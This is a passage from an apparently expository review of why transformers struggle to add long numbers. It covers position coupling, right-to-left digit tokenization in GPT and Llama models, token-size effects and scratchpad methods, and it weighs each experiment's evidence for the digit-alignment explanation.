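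The proof sets the network's weights by hand. Seventeen entries of each vector hold the digit and intermediate results. The rest hold two codes made of 1s and −1s, one for the token's own position ID and one for the next ID up. A code with P entries can distinguish 2^P IDs, so the limit grows exponentially with P. The formula subtracts 2 because the signs and the extra answer digit each need an ID.

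The two heads find digits by comparing codes. IDs fall by one with each answer digit, so the first head attends to tokens whose ID is one lower than the current token's. These are the two digits being added in the next column. The head also attends equally to the marker at the start of the sequence, which counts as zero, so each digit gets a third of the weight. Multiplying the result by 3 gives the sum of the two digits.

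The second head works out the carry by looking for tokens with the same ID as the current one. These are the two question digits of the column just finished, a and b, and its answer digit, c. The school method makes c equal to a + b, plus 1 if a carry came in, minus 10 if a carry went out. Rearranging gives

a + b − c = 10 × (carry out) − (carry in)

where each carry is 0 or 1. The result is 9 or 10 if the column passes on a carry and −1 or 0 if it doesn't. The network can therefore read the carry from a single column, however far to the right the chain of carries began.

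For 653 + 049, the calculation goes like this:

| Token just read | First head: next column | Second head: a + b − c | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| = | 3 + 9 = 12 | No finished column, so no carry | 2 |
| 2 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 9 − 2 = 10, so carry 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 5 + 4 − 0 = 9, so carry 1 | 7 |
| 7 | No digits left, so 0 | 6 + 0 − 7 = −1, so no carry | 0 |

In the tens column, 5 + 4 is only 9, so it is the answer digit, 0, that reveals the carry.

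The feedforward block combines the two heads' results by adding the digit sum, a tenth of a + b − c, and 0.21. For the hundreds digit, this gives 6 + 0.9 + 0.21 = 7.11. The block turns any value from 7 to 7.5, or from 17 to 17.5, into the digit 7. These ranges leave room for small errors from attention that leaks to other tokens. Longer sums need larger attention scores to keep the leak small enough, but the scores need to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

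The network also stops at the right point without counting. The last digit of the answer has no corresponding digit in the question, so once that digit is written, the second head attends only to it and the beginning marker. The marker's share of the attention weight rises from a quarter to a half, and the feedforward block uses this increase as the signal to end.

A companion result shows that a one-layer model with no position encoding must give the same first answer digit to any two questions that contain the same tokens in a different order, if the last token is the same. Cho and colleagues calculated that such a model could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right. Index hints would not help this model, because a6b5c3 and a3b5c6 contain the same tokens. A second layer could use the order of the tokens to join each marker to its digit, but position coupling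 puts the digit and its ID in the same vector from the start.

The researchers offer this result as an explanation of failures they had already seen in shallow models. Explanations that come after the data can be adjusted to fit it, but this one is a proof, so it can't be.

### Does the trained model do the same thing?

The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. To see what training finds, Cho and colleagues trained a one-layer, two-head model on sums of up to five digits and averaged its attention over 10,000 six-digit sums. One head attended to the two digits of the next column, and the other to all three digits of the column just finished. The heads in the hand-built network split the task in the same way, and the researchers conclude that the trained model had learned digit addition and carry prediction as separate components.

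The match is striking because training rewarded only correct answers, not any particular pattern of attention. The researchers describe the way the trained heads divide the work as a discovery, not as something they predicted, so the match is better classed as a resemblance they noticed and then interpreted.

Attention patterns also show only which tokens a head could be using. Unlike Quirke and Barez, Cho and colleagues do not report disabling any heads.

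For alignment, however, accuracy is enough evidence when the model has only one layer. A one-layer model that adds 200-digit numbers must be using the position IDs to tell the columns apart, because it scores each token using only the token and its ID and has no other way to distinguish the order of the question's digits. Swapping the IDs on the 4 and the 9 in 653 + 049, for example, would give the model the same set of vectors as 653 + 094, so it would have to give the same answer. This reasoning doesn't apply to deeper models, which can also infer token order from the causal mask.

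How the trained model carries is less certain. It might use the finished answer digit, as the hand-built network does, or it might look several columns to the right and work out the carry from the digits being added. Random test sums hardly distinguish the two methods, because long chains of carries are rare. A model that looked only four columns to the right would get about 1% of random 200-digit sums wrong, well below the 5% error rate that Cho and colleagues allow.

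Changing an answer digit would be a better test. After the model has written 2 and 0 for 653 + 049, a researcher could replace the 0 with a 9 and let the model continue. The hand-built network's rule would then give 5 + 4 − 9 = 0, which means no carry, so the next digit should be 6. A model that works out carries from the question alone should still write 7.

### Layers, padding and reversal

Extra layers did not help with addition. After training on up to 30 digits, models with one to five layers performed similarly on longer sums, and six-layer models did slightly worse. Lack of capacity can't explain the drop, because a larger model can always implement the same solution as a smaller one. After seeing this result, Cho and colleagues hypothesized that deeper models more easily learn shortcuts that work only at the lengths seen in training. The best six-layer runs were nearly perfect up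 to 200 digits, so the extra layers seem to make good solutions less likely but still possible.

The effect of the number format depended on how many layers the model had. One-layer models were nearly perfect on long sums when the numbers were padded and either the answer alone or all three numbers were reversed. Padding helped them somewhat even without reversal. Six-layer models did better than one-layer models on unpadded or unreversed numbers, but they did slightly worse with padding and reversal than without them.

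The hand-built network suggests why padding might matter even though the IDs already show which digits match. Its first head works only if every column contains two digits. Without padding, the hundreds column of 653 + 49 contains only the 6, which would get half the attention instead of a third. Multiplying by 3 would then give 9 instead of 6. A larger network could implement a more complicated rule that handles columns with either one or two digits.

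Reversal matters for the carry because a network that writes the most significant digit first can't consult an answer digit it has not yet written. So the construction gives good reasons for the small models' results. But Cho and colleagues chose their format to keep the algorithm simple and then tested the alternatives. They explained the large models' opposite preference only afterward, again by suggesting that these models learn shortcuts.

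### Copying and two-digit multiplication

Copying a string of digits requires matching positions but no arithmetic, so position coupling should help if it works by matching positions. One-layer models with coupled IDs, trained on strings of up to 40 digits, copied 300-digit strings almost perfectly and reversed them equally well. Six-layer models with random-start APE or no position encoding failed just beyond their training lengths. Hattie Zhou and colleagues had classed copying with repeated tokens as hard because a model must keep its place by position, and shared IDs remove that difficulty. The alignment explanation clearly implies this result, although nobody published the prediction in advance.

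It is less obvious that position coupling should help with multiplication by a two-digit number, because each answer digit depends on several digits of the question but shares its position ID with at most two of them. Cho and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by two-digit numbers. One-layer models could not learn even the training problems. Models with two or more layers generalized to numbers of about 90 digits.

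The researchers also built a two-layer network with ten heads that can do this multiplication for exponentially long numbers. Its first layer finds the ones and tens digits of the short number, and its second copies those digits together with the relevant part of the long number. They believe two layers are the minimum because the one-layer models failed in the experiment. The theorem shows only that two layers are enough, so it did not predict the one-layer failure.

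### More numbers and longer products

In those experiments, the number of operands (the numbers to be added or multiplied) never changed. Later in 2024, in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, four of the six researchers tried to extend position coupling to sums with more operands than any in training, and to multiplication in which both numbers could grow.

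Column IDs alone were not enough for either task. The addition models trained on sums of two to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When all digits of the same significance shared an ID, the models learned the training range but scored close to zero outside it. The IDs marked which digits to add, but the number of digits in each column grew with the number of operands.

The researchers therefore had the model write intermediate results in a scratchpad before the final answer. For 57 + 48 + 96, the scratchpad contains the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, with their digits reversed. Each step adds one new number to the last total, so the model needs only a few earlier tokens for each digit it writes. This fits the theory in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in LLMs*, by Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, that models generalize to longer inputs when each new token depends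 on a small, fixed number of earlier ones.

The scratchpad requires the model to find the right number as well as the right column, so each token has two IDs, one for its column and one for the operand or running total it belongs to.

With both changes, the best design had two layers with two heads each. Its median accuracy was at least 90% for every combination of up to 30 numbers and 30 digits, three times the training range for each. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90% accuracy would mean about one error in every 10,000 tokens if errors were independent. Models with the same scratchpad but either no position encoding or FIRE failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits. So neither the scratchpad nor the column IDs would have been enough alone.

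The researchers' rationale for combining the two implied that attention should reach a fixed number of tokens at each step. They checked this in a trained one-layer model on sums of 11 numbers, one more than in training, and most steps showed the expected pattern. A model with FIRE and no scratchpad instead attended to one digit from each of the 11 numbers at once. As in the earlier work, they compared attention patterns but did not intervene on the model.

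They also proved that a one-layer network with four heads can add exponentially many numbers of exponential length. Trained one-layer models with four heads did well, while those with two heads failed on longer numbers. These results agree with the theorem but don't follow from it, because the theorem doesn't establish whether two heads could be enough.

Models with eight heads did worse than those with four, which a theory about capacity would not predict. After seeing this result, the researchers suspected that each head had become too small, because they had divided the same total size among more heads. They then tested this explanation with new models, and the results supported it. Eight-head models trained with larger heads did better, and four-head models trained with smaller heads did worse.

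The gap between the theorems and what happens in training is clearer with embedding size. The theorem requires the embedding dimension to grow only with the logarithm of the problem size, so small embeddings should be enough, but in practice models with small embeddings did much worse. The researchers believe that larger embeddings make it easier for training to find a good solution. Varying the number of training examples between 20,000 and 10 million made no significant difference.

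Full multiplication needed a longer scratchpad and three position IDs per token. For 37 × 925, the model first writes 37 × 5, 37 × 2 and 37 × 9, then adds the results with the appropriate shifts. After training on numbers of up to ten digits, the models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%.

Without the scratchpad, models with coupled IDs failed at multiplication even within the training range. McLeish and colleagues had reached nearly perfect accuracy in that range with Abacus embeddings and no scratchpad, although the two schemes number digits in almost the same way. The position coupling researchers suspect that the results differ mainly because the two groups programmed the attention layers differently. They also note that McLeish and colleagues used looped layers and input injection. Nobody had predicted the discrepancy.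 Finding its cause would require running both schemes in the same code.

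## What does right-to-left number tokenization show?

Abacus embeddings and position coupling both need a separate token for every digit. Many large language models read up to three digits as one token, so the grouping depends on which end of the number the tokenizer starts from. Most of these tokenizers start from the left (L2R). Starting from the right (R2L) gives each token the same place values in every number. Researchers can also change the grouping in a trained model, so any improvement occurs in the same model that was failing, whereas most tests of position schemes compare two separately trained networks.

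### Where the token boundaries fall

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, illustrate the difference with 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

| Direction | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2R | 830, 208, 0 | 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 |
| R2L | 8, 302, 080 | 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 |

With R2L tokens, the sum splits into three smaller ones: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. Each answer token depends on the two input tokens in the same place and on any carry from the right.

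With L2R tokens, the two inputs are split at the same places because they have the same length. But the answer has an extra digit, which shifts its token boundaries by one place. The answer token 315 holds the ten-thousands, thousands and hundreds digits. The thousands and hundreds digits come from the input tokens 208 and 945, while the ten-thousands digit comes from the last digits of the previous tokens, 830 and 352. The place value of an L2R token depends on the length of the number. The first token is in units of ten thousand in a seven-digit number and a hundred thousand in an eight-digit one.

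### Forcing the cuts with commas

Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' tokenizer had a token for every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three starting from the left. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, not tokens, so the researchers forced right-to-left grouping by writing numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080. This works because a comma is always a separate token.

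The main test had 90 sums, ten for each pairing of seven-, eight- and nine-digit numbers. Each prompt began with eight solved examples in the same format as the question. Adding commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

This experiment tests the effect of alignment on numbers of familiar lengths, not length generalization. The training data presumably included many numbers of seven to nine digits, and the solved examples had the same lengths as the question. Singh and Strouse suggest that three-digit tokens might help with longer numbers because carries would cross fewer token boundaries, but they did not test this.

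### Could something else explain the gain?

Commas might have helped because people normally write large numbers with them, so the model had seen more numbers in that form. To check, the researchers replaced the commas with spaces, periods, dollar signs or hash signs, as in 8#302#080, and the choice of separator made little difference. However, the groups, such as 302 and 080, are the same ones that appear in ordinary text with commas, so the model may have had more practice with them regardless of the separator.

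Separators also add tokens, and each extra token gives the model another round of computation. Singh and Strouse used two controls to test whether this explains the R2L advantage. First, they put separators into the L2R grouping (830,208,0), which adds as many tokens as R2L does. Accuracy stayed far below the R2L level and was often worse than with no separators. The model sometimes added zeros to the short last group, apparently as a correction, so the odd format may itself have caused some errors. Second, they added spaces around the plus and equals signs, which lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to as many as 240, compared with 247 for R2L. This didn't raise accuracy to the R2L level either. Together, the two controls make extra computation an unlikely explanation for the R2L advantage, though the spaces add tokens only before the answer, while commas also add them within it.

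The model could recover the individual digits from L2R tokens, but it did not regroup them on its own while adding. The researchers gave it plain numbers and used the solved examples to prompt it to repeat the problem with commas before answering. It then did nearly as well as when it was given the numbers with commas. If it had been unable to work out the digits, it should also have failed to copy the problem into the new format.

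A further control tested whether writing the answer in R2L groups could alone explain that result. The model saw the plain problem and wrote its answer with commas, without repeating the problem first. This helped less than repeating the problem did, so matching groups in the question and answer evidently matter, as the alignment explanation implies.

### The fourth digit

In the main test, GPT-3.5 seemed to make errors with L2R tokenization more often when the answer had more digits than either input. To check this, Singh and Strouse wrote 1,300 new problems, 100 for each possible combination of input and answer lengths from seven to nine digits.

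With left-to-right tokens, the model's accuracy was 8.25% on the 400 problems with a longer answer and about 94% on the other 900. With right-to-left tokens, it made 25 errors across all 1,300 problems.

On the longer answers, 365 of the 367 errors had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The other two responses were invalid or had the wrong length. The fourth digit begins the second answer token, like the 3 in 315, and is the one that depends on the ends of the previous input tokens. The model seems to have guessed it. Its accuracy of 8.25% is close to the 10% that guessing one digit would give, and its probabilities were about equally spread out whether it was right or wrong.

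Mismatched boundaries may therefore explain why GPT-3.5 had trouble with the fourth digit, but not why it had much less trouble with the seventh, which it got wrong only some of the time. In the worked example, the seventh digit is the 3 in 36. It too begins a token, and it depends on the last digits of 208 and 945.

Misaligned inputs also did less harm than a simple alignment account would suggest. In 900 problems, the answer was no longer than the longer input. The two inputs differed in length in 600 of these, so their L2R tokens did not line up. The model made 56 errors on the 900, so even if all of them were among those 600, it got more than 90% of the 600 right. Apparently the model could answer accurately as long as the answer's token boundaries matched those of one input.

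Carries don't seem to explain the errors on longer answers, even though a longer answer always involves a final carry. Accuracy showed no trend with the number of carries in either direction of tokenization. The researchers excluded longer answers from the L2R analysis because the model missed nearly all of them, but the R2L results include sums with the same final carry, and the model rarely got those wrong.

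Matching boundaries removed the guessing, but most of the remaining errors may come from an occasional failure to pass a carry between tokens. Of the 25 R2L errors, 24 were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token arrives. The same was true of 51 of the 56 L2R errors on the shorter answers.

### What did Singh and Strouse expect?

Singh and Strouse say they hypothesized that left-to-right (L2R) tokenization harms arithmetic and then tested this. The hypothesis implied that right-to-left (R2L) tokenization would do better, but not by how much. They published it together with the results, so nobody can check when they formed it.

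The researchers first noticed the effect of longer answers in the initial 90 sums, then wrote new problems to test whether it would appear again. This was a good test of whether the pattern was real, but a weaker test of the explanation, because they proposed misaligned boundaries as the cause after they had seen the pattern.

"Tokenization counts" describes the pattern of fourth-digit errors as not at all intuitive and takes it as a sign that the model follows a systematic but flawed procedure instead of loosely matching the sum to similar ones from training. That inference seems reasonable, but nobody had used the alignment explanation to predict which digit would fail.

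Singh and Strouse also ran the test on five other OpenAI models. The gap between directions was just as large in later versions of GPT-3.5, smaller in GPT-4, especially its June 2023 version, and larger again in GPT-4 Turbo. Longer answers were again the main source of L2R errors. They suggest that larger models handle awkward tokens better, which would fit these results if GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than GPT-4. However, OpenAI had not published the models' sizes, and this explanation also came after the results.

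### The same change without separators

Researchers can feed any tokens they like to a model whose weights are public. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens?* with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model that normally groups digits in threes from left to right. Switching the question to right-to-left groups, without retraining the model, raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers.

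This result answers two of the doubts about the comma experiments. The numbers had no separators, and a ten-digit number takes four tokens in either direction, so the model got no extra computation from a longer question. Zheng and colleagues drew on the paper by Singh and Strouse, who had published their explanation more than a year earlier and so could not have fitted it to a result on Llama 3.1. The explanation implied the direction of the change, but again not its size.

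Right-to-left (R2L) grouping also shows that changing the tokenization can help after training. It uses only tokens that the model already has, so it is an exception to Ni's argument that such benefits depend on decisions made before training. The argument does hold for a new vocabulary.

A similar experiment in Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* shows how the effect of R2L varies with number length. Switching Llama 3 8B Instruct to R2L raised its average accuracy on addition from 69.9% to 79.1%. The researchers found no significant difference for subtraction, multiplication or division. On additions with longer answers, the advantage of R2L followed a three-digit cycle. It appeared when the inputs were one digit longer than a multiple of three, grew with the next digit, then vanished at the next multiple of three. Zheng and colleagues tested only ten-digit numbers, one of the lengths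 at which R2L should help.

Alignment explains only part of the cycle. When the length is a multiple of three, both directions split the inputs identically, which would explain why the gap narrows. But if the answer has an extra digit, only R2L aligns the answer's token boundaries with those of the inputs. For example, in 999 + 111 = 1110, R2L splits the answer into 1 and 110, while L2R splits it into 111 and 0. R2L should therefore still have had an advantage, but L2R did slightly better. The model's long training on L2R answers might explain this, but Hugging Face doesn't test that.

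### Training models with different tokens

Changing how a trained model's numbers are tokenized does not show which scheme is best to train with. Singh and Strouse described the ideal experiment, training the same architecture on the same data with different number tokens, but said it was too expensive for academic researchers. Hugging Face has since run a modest version, training models of about 1.45 billion parameters on roughly 120 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Models with larger vocabularies, which take up more parameters, had fewer layers to keep total parameter counts about equal.

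The test covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with both whole numbers and decimals. These are the average accuracies:

| Digits | Three-digit L2R | Three-digit R2L | Single-digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 5% | 14% |

Right-to-left tokenization beat left-to-right at every number length, and Hugging Face describes most of the improvements as significant, except for multiplication. But the differences are only two to four percentage points, and right-to-left leads by three points even on one-digit numbers, which are a single token in both schemes. Noise or the handling of decimals may therefore account for some of its advantage on longer numbers.

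Single-digit tokens, whose boundaries always align, had a much larger advantage on numbers of three or more digits. At three digits, most of that advantage must come from something other than alignment, because a three-digit whole number is one token in both L2R and R2L. Single-digit tokens still scored 26% at that length, compared with 11% for R2L.

One candidate is how much a model has to compute at once. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, point out that a model with three-digit tokens must produce three digits of the answer in one step, and that it gets no partial credit in training for getting two of the three right. A model with single-digit tokens can output one digit and then use it to compute the next.

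To separate this from the effect of reading the question, they trained small four-layer models on three-digit sums in reversed digit order and varied the tokens of the question and the answer independently. These are the average scores of the five best saved models in each condition:

| Question tokens | Answer tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
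| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues predicted that how the answer was tokenized would matter, but not how the question was. They report that training speed and reliability followed that pattern. But when the answer was a whole-number token, changing the question to single digits raised the best accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%, so the form of the question seems to matter as well.

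They also trained simple classifiers to read the answer's digits from the models' internal activity just before the answer began. The classifiers could find all three digits in models that wrote the whole number at once, but only the first digit to be written in models that wrote one digit at a time. This supports the idea that the size of the answer tokens changes how a model computes the sum, even when every column lines up.

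The experiment concerns the size of tokens, not the direction in which numbers are split, but it complicates comparisons between commercial models. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens without mentioning the difference.

### What do current models use?

Developers use different schemes. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Baeumel and colleagues list Mistral and Google's Gemma models among those that use single digits. *TokEval* (2026) describes GPT-4o's groups as left-aligned, so OpenAI kept the L2R rule after Singh and Strouse's paper.

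Anthropic's Claude is harder to classify because the company has not published the details. Singh and Strouse found no consistent rule in the tokenizer of Claude 2.1. Hugging Face repeats a rumor that Claude uses R2L groups. But *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude's rules, reconstructed by probing its tokenizer, produce the same groups of one to three digits as GPT-4o's.

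At least one large model uses R2L tokenization. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters whose tokenizer splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, and cites Singh and Strouse's result as the reason. The report compares vocabulary sizes but not digit-splitting rules, so the model's performance is not evidence for or against R2L. The team had to replace its first R2L splitting rule, which took minutes to process some documents with very long strings of digits.

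An R2L rule also does nothing if the vocabulary has no multi-digit tokens. *TokEval* tried an R2L rule with UnigramLM, a training method that selects a vocabulary by statistical fit. The resulting tokenizer's only number tokens were the ten single digits, the same as without the rule.

### Misaligned answers from newer models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether large models still misalign digits. They had several models from 2024 and 2025 add pairs of random numbers of equal length, with 100 sums at each length from one to 100 digits. Every model that did not run code scored well below 100% on long sums.

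The researchers then looked for the wrong answers that misalignment would produce. They counted an error as misalignment if at least its first six digits matched the result of adding the numbers with one shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time. Thousands of answers passed, and misalignment was the most common kind of error for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.1, most errors were wrong carries in columns that total 9 or 10.

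The size of the shift varied with the model. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted digits by three places, which is one token if their tokenizers group digits in threes. Gemini and Gemma models most often shifted them by one place, and Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. Bie and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenization. A general weakness at arithmetic would not produce shifts of one whole token. Single-digit tokens remove mismatched token boundaries, but the one-place shifts show that a model can still misalign digits without them.

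GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, where its L2R groups coincide with R2L groups. The result resembles the cycle in Llama 3, but mismatched boundaries alone don't explain it. The two numbers always had the same length, so their token boundaries always matched each other. When the answer had an extra digit, its L2R boundaries shifted by one place, whatever the length. GPT-5 may tend to write or work out its answers in groups of thousands, which would explain a cycle because these groups match the input tokens only at multiples of three. Putting commas into the questions would test this guess.

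Bie and colleagues did not compare left-to-right (L2R) with right-to-left (R2L) tokenization, so the gap between the two is best documented in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama 3 family. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested. Ni's results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 show that longer numbers still lowered accuracy in 2026, but they don't separate the effect of tokenization direction from other causes.

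### A calculator that worked better left-aligned

Right-aligned designs do not always work better, even if R2L grouping helps by fixing the place value of each token. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, found that right alignment worked worse when they built a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B. Their added module reads the numbers from the model's internal activity, computes the exact result and feeds it back into the model. Training leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts only the parts of the module that read the numbers and return the result.

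The module stores each number in a fixed row of slots, ten in the paper's illustration. In the right-aligned version, the ones digit goes in the last slot, so each slot has a fixed place value. In the left-aligned version, the first digit goes in the first slot and placeholders fill the end, so the calculator has to count the placeholders to work out how large the number is.

The right-aligned version in many cases failed to learn or did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, even though it seems more natural. The left-aligned version reached 98% to 99% accuracy on a benchmark of the four basic operations with numbers of up to five digits, compared with 70% for fine-tuning without the calculator. Dietz and Klakow don't give separate scores for the right-aligned runs.

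They attribute the difference to the model's L2R tokens. The fourth digit from the left is always the first digit of the second token, so the module can learn one rule for filling the fourth slot. The ones digit can be the first, second or third digit of the last token. To fill a right-aligned slot, the module needs the length of the whole number. For example, Llama splits 12345678 into 123, 456, 78 and 123456789 into 123, 456, 789. The token 123 fills the same three slots for both numbers if the row is left-aligned, but different slots if it is right-aligned.

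The result contradicts the idea that right alignment is always better, but not the idea that boundaries should match. It also gives some support to Singh and Strouse's diagnosis, because it suggests that place value is hard to extract from L2R tokens. The module doesn't show how Llama itself adds, since an exact calculator does the arithmetic. Dietz and Klakow also worked out their explanation after the right-aligned version had failed. Their explanation can be tested, because it implies that the right-aligned calculator should be the easier one to train in a model trained with R2L tokens.

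## Is digit alignment enough for longer addition, and is it needed?

A model might need more than digit alignment to add long numbers, so it could still fail even with perfect column labels. The labels might also be unnecessary, if models without them can add equally long numbers in other ways.

### Column labels on familiar sums

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* directly tests whether labels are enough. Its author, Seine Shintani, trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, padded with zeros, as in 49+07=056. These sums include every combination of two digits and a carry, so later failures can't come from a digit-addition rule missing from the training data.

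Shintani then wrote the same sums with three-digit numbers, as in 049+007=0056. The arithmetic is unchanged, because the extra column contains only zeros. The models used several position schemes, including simplified versions of position coupling and Abacus embeddings. These are the average exact-match scores over five random seeds:

| Position scheme | Two-digit sums from training | Same sums in three-digit layout | Larger three-digit sums |
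|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute embeddings | 92.00% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Coupled IDs | 79.90% | 0.00% | 0.22% |
| Digit numbering based on Abacus | 42.88% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| No position encoding | 9.44% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Absolute embeddings, also trained on the new layout | 58.86% | 44.26% | 0.00% |

Coupled IDs helped a little with individual characters. Given the correct text so far, the coupled models correctly predicted the next character of the new layout 33% of the time, compared with 20% for models with absolute embeddings. But the coupled models never got a whole answer right. Shintani concludes that in this setting a better position scheme can't replace training on the new layout.

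The models that scored 44.26% had trained on the same sums used in the test, and they got none of the larger three-digit sums right, such as 241 + 320. The comparison therefore shows that labels alone failed here, but not that seeing a new layout teaches a model to add longer numbers.

### A hundreds digit that only signals a carry

Shintani next examined the remaining errors in models that had both coupled IDs and training on the new layout. The sum of two numbers below 100 is at most 198, so its hundreds digit is always the carry from the tens column, either 0 or 1. A model can therefore get every training example right by writing that carry as the hundreds digit. On 241 + 320 = 561, such a model would write 0 in the hundreds column instead of 5.

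The models strongly preferred the flag digit. To find out what would change this, Shintani trained some models on extra sums that targeted the mistake and a control group on the same amount of extra data containing only familiar sums. The targeted sums reversed the preference, while the control group kept it, so the reversal came from the kind of sums added and not from the extra training data alone.

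Even so, the models with targeted training got at most 4.5% of three-digit sums completely right. They got the top two digits right in 31% to 69% of cases, depending on the carries, but both lower digits were also right in only 5% to 8% of those cases.

A further experiment compared four equal-sized sets of extra training examples. Training on the upper digits alone barely improved on a control. Training on the lower digits alone helped more, and training on the lower digits together with the correct upper digits helped most, raising exact match from 31–42% to 54–70%. The sets ranked the same way in two-layer models. When those models got the top two digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was almost always the only mistake.

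Labels can't fix the carry flag problem. A model may correctly identify the digits in the hundreds column and still have learned the wrong rule for adding them, because its training data never contradicted that rule. Hattie Zhou and colleagues had this kind of failure in mind when they required training data varied enough to rule out shortcuts.

### Why larger experiments avoid these failures

These results do not contradict the successes of McLeish, Cho and their colleagues, because the experiments differ in several important ways.

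Shintani describes the position schemes as inspired by the published ones, not as exact copies. Cho and colleagues reversed the answer and McLeish and colleagues reversed all the numbers, but Shintani's models wrote all numbers in the ordinary order. Shintani also doesn't mention using random starting IDs. Without them, the fourth answer digit in the new layout would have had an ID that never appeared in training.

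The original training set also contained only two-digit sums, so nothing in it required the model to learn that the tens digit can move. Hattie Zhou's counting models, trained on sequences of a single length, also did not generalize to other lengths. In the larger experiments, lengths varied and numbering started at random, so the same ID marked the top column in some examples and a middle column in others. A model that treated one column as only a carry flag would have kept making mistakes in training.

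The models were also very small. Each token's vector had 16 entries in the first experiments, compared with 512 in the main position coupling models. Cho's hand-built network needs at least 21, although another design might need fewer. Depth is a less likely cause, since a single layer was enough for Cho's trained models. The coupled models also got a fifth of their training sums wrong, while the models in the larger experiments got nearly all of theirs right.

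The alignment explanation holds only under some conditions. Column labels can help a model generalize from 20 or 30 digits to well over 100 if it has trained on many lengths and simpler rules don't fit the data. They don't teach the rest of the procedure to a model that has seen only one length. The paired-digit format had already suggested this, because it failed even though it put matching digits side by side.

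*Rational Transductors* (2026) attributes the failure on longer sums to carries instead. A standard transformer trained on sums of 10 to 40 digits scored 0% at 100 digits. A new type of network, which keeps a running state that can record a carry, learned the exact rule for addition in an experiment that tested lengths of up to 1,000 digits.

However, the standard transformer's learned embeddings for later positions would have been untrained, so it would probably have failed whether or not it could handle carries. The new network worked digit by digit without position encoding, so it presumably received the digits already paired. If so, the experiment shows how to extend carrying to longer numbers once the digits are aligned.

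### What can a model do without?

Every correct method of addition needs alignment in one sense. Changing the tens digit of either number changes the tens digit of the answer, so a model that is always right must combine the two tens digits. It can do this without labels, but then it has to find the matching digits another way.

That is hard partly because longer sums present a model with unfamiliar positions and distances at the same time. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated the two in a copying task by keeping the text length fixed at 256 tokens and varying only how far back the model had to look.

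Nevermann and Gros trained models to copy tokens after delays of 15 to 25 tokens. The models copied well within that range and worse outside it. Accuracy fell fastest with rotary embeddings, and models without position encoding did best. The study did not test addition, but it shows that an unfamiliar distance can cause errors even when every position is familiar.

*Position as Probability* (2025) reports that attention bias calibration, a method by Duan and colleagues, reached 100% accuracy on 50-digit sums after training on six digits, without index hints. The method adds fixed biases to the attention scores. These can steer attention toward matching digits, so the method probably still relies on digit alignment, built into the attention layers.

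### Copying out the sum after every column

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, had a model write out its working in a way that imitates a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. At each step, the model copies what remains of the sum with a few small changes. For 4324 + 139 = 4463, it writes:

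| Column | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | 4324+139 |
| Ones | 432e+13j(1,3) |
| Tens | 43c+1d(0,63) |
| Hundreds | 4d+b(0,463) |
| Thousands | e+^(0,4463) |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits the model is adding. In the ones column, e is 4 and j is 9, so the parentheses contain the carry, 1, and the answer so far, 3. The next line leaves out the marked digits, and a caret shows that a number has no digits left.

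The next two digits to add are therefore always at the ends of the two remaining numbers, however long the sum is. Because the scratchpad aligns the digits, the model doesn't have to compute how far apart matching digits were in the question. Its main remaining task is to copy long strings accurately.

Hou and colleagues used Hard-ALiBi, a position encoding in which some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens and the others have no position information. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model was 98% accurate on 100-digit addition. Results varied across five random seeds, though less than Yongchao Zhou's results did.

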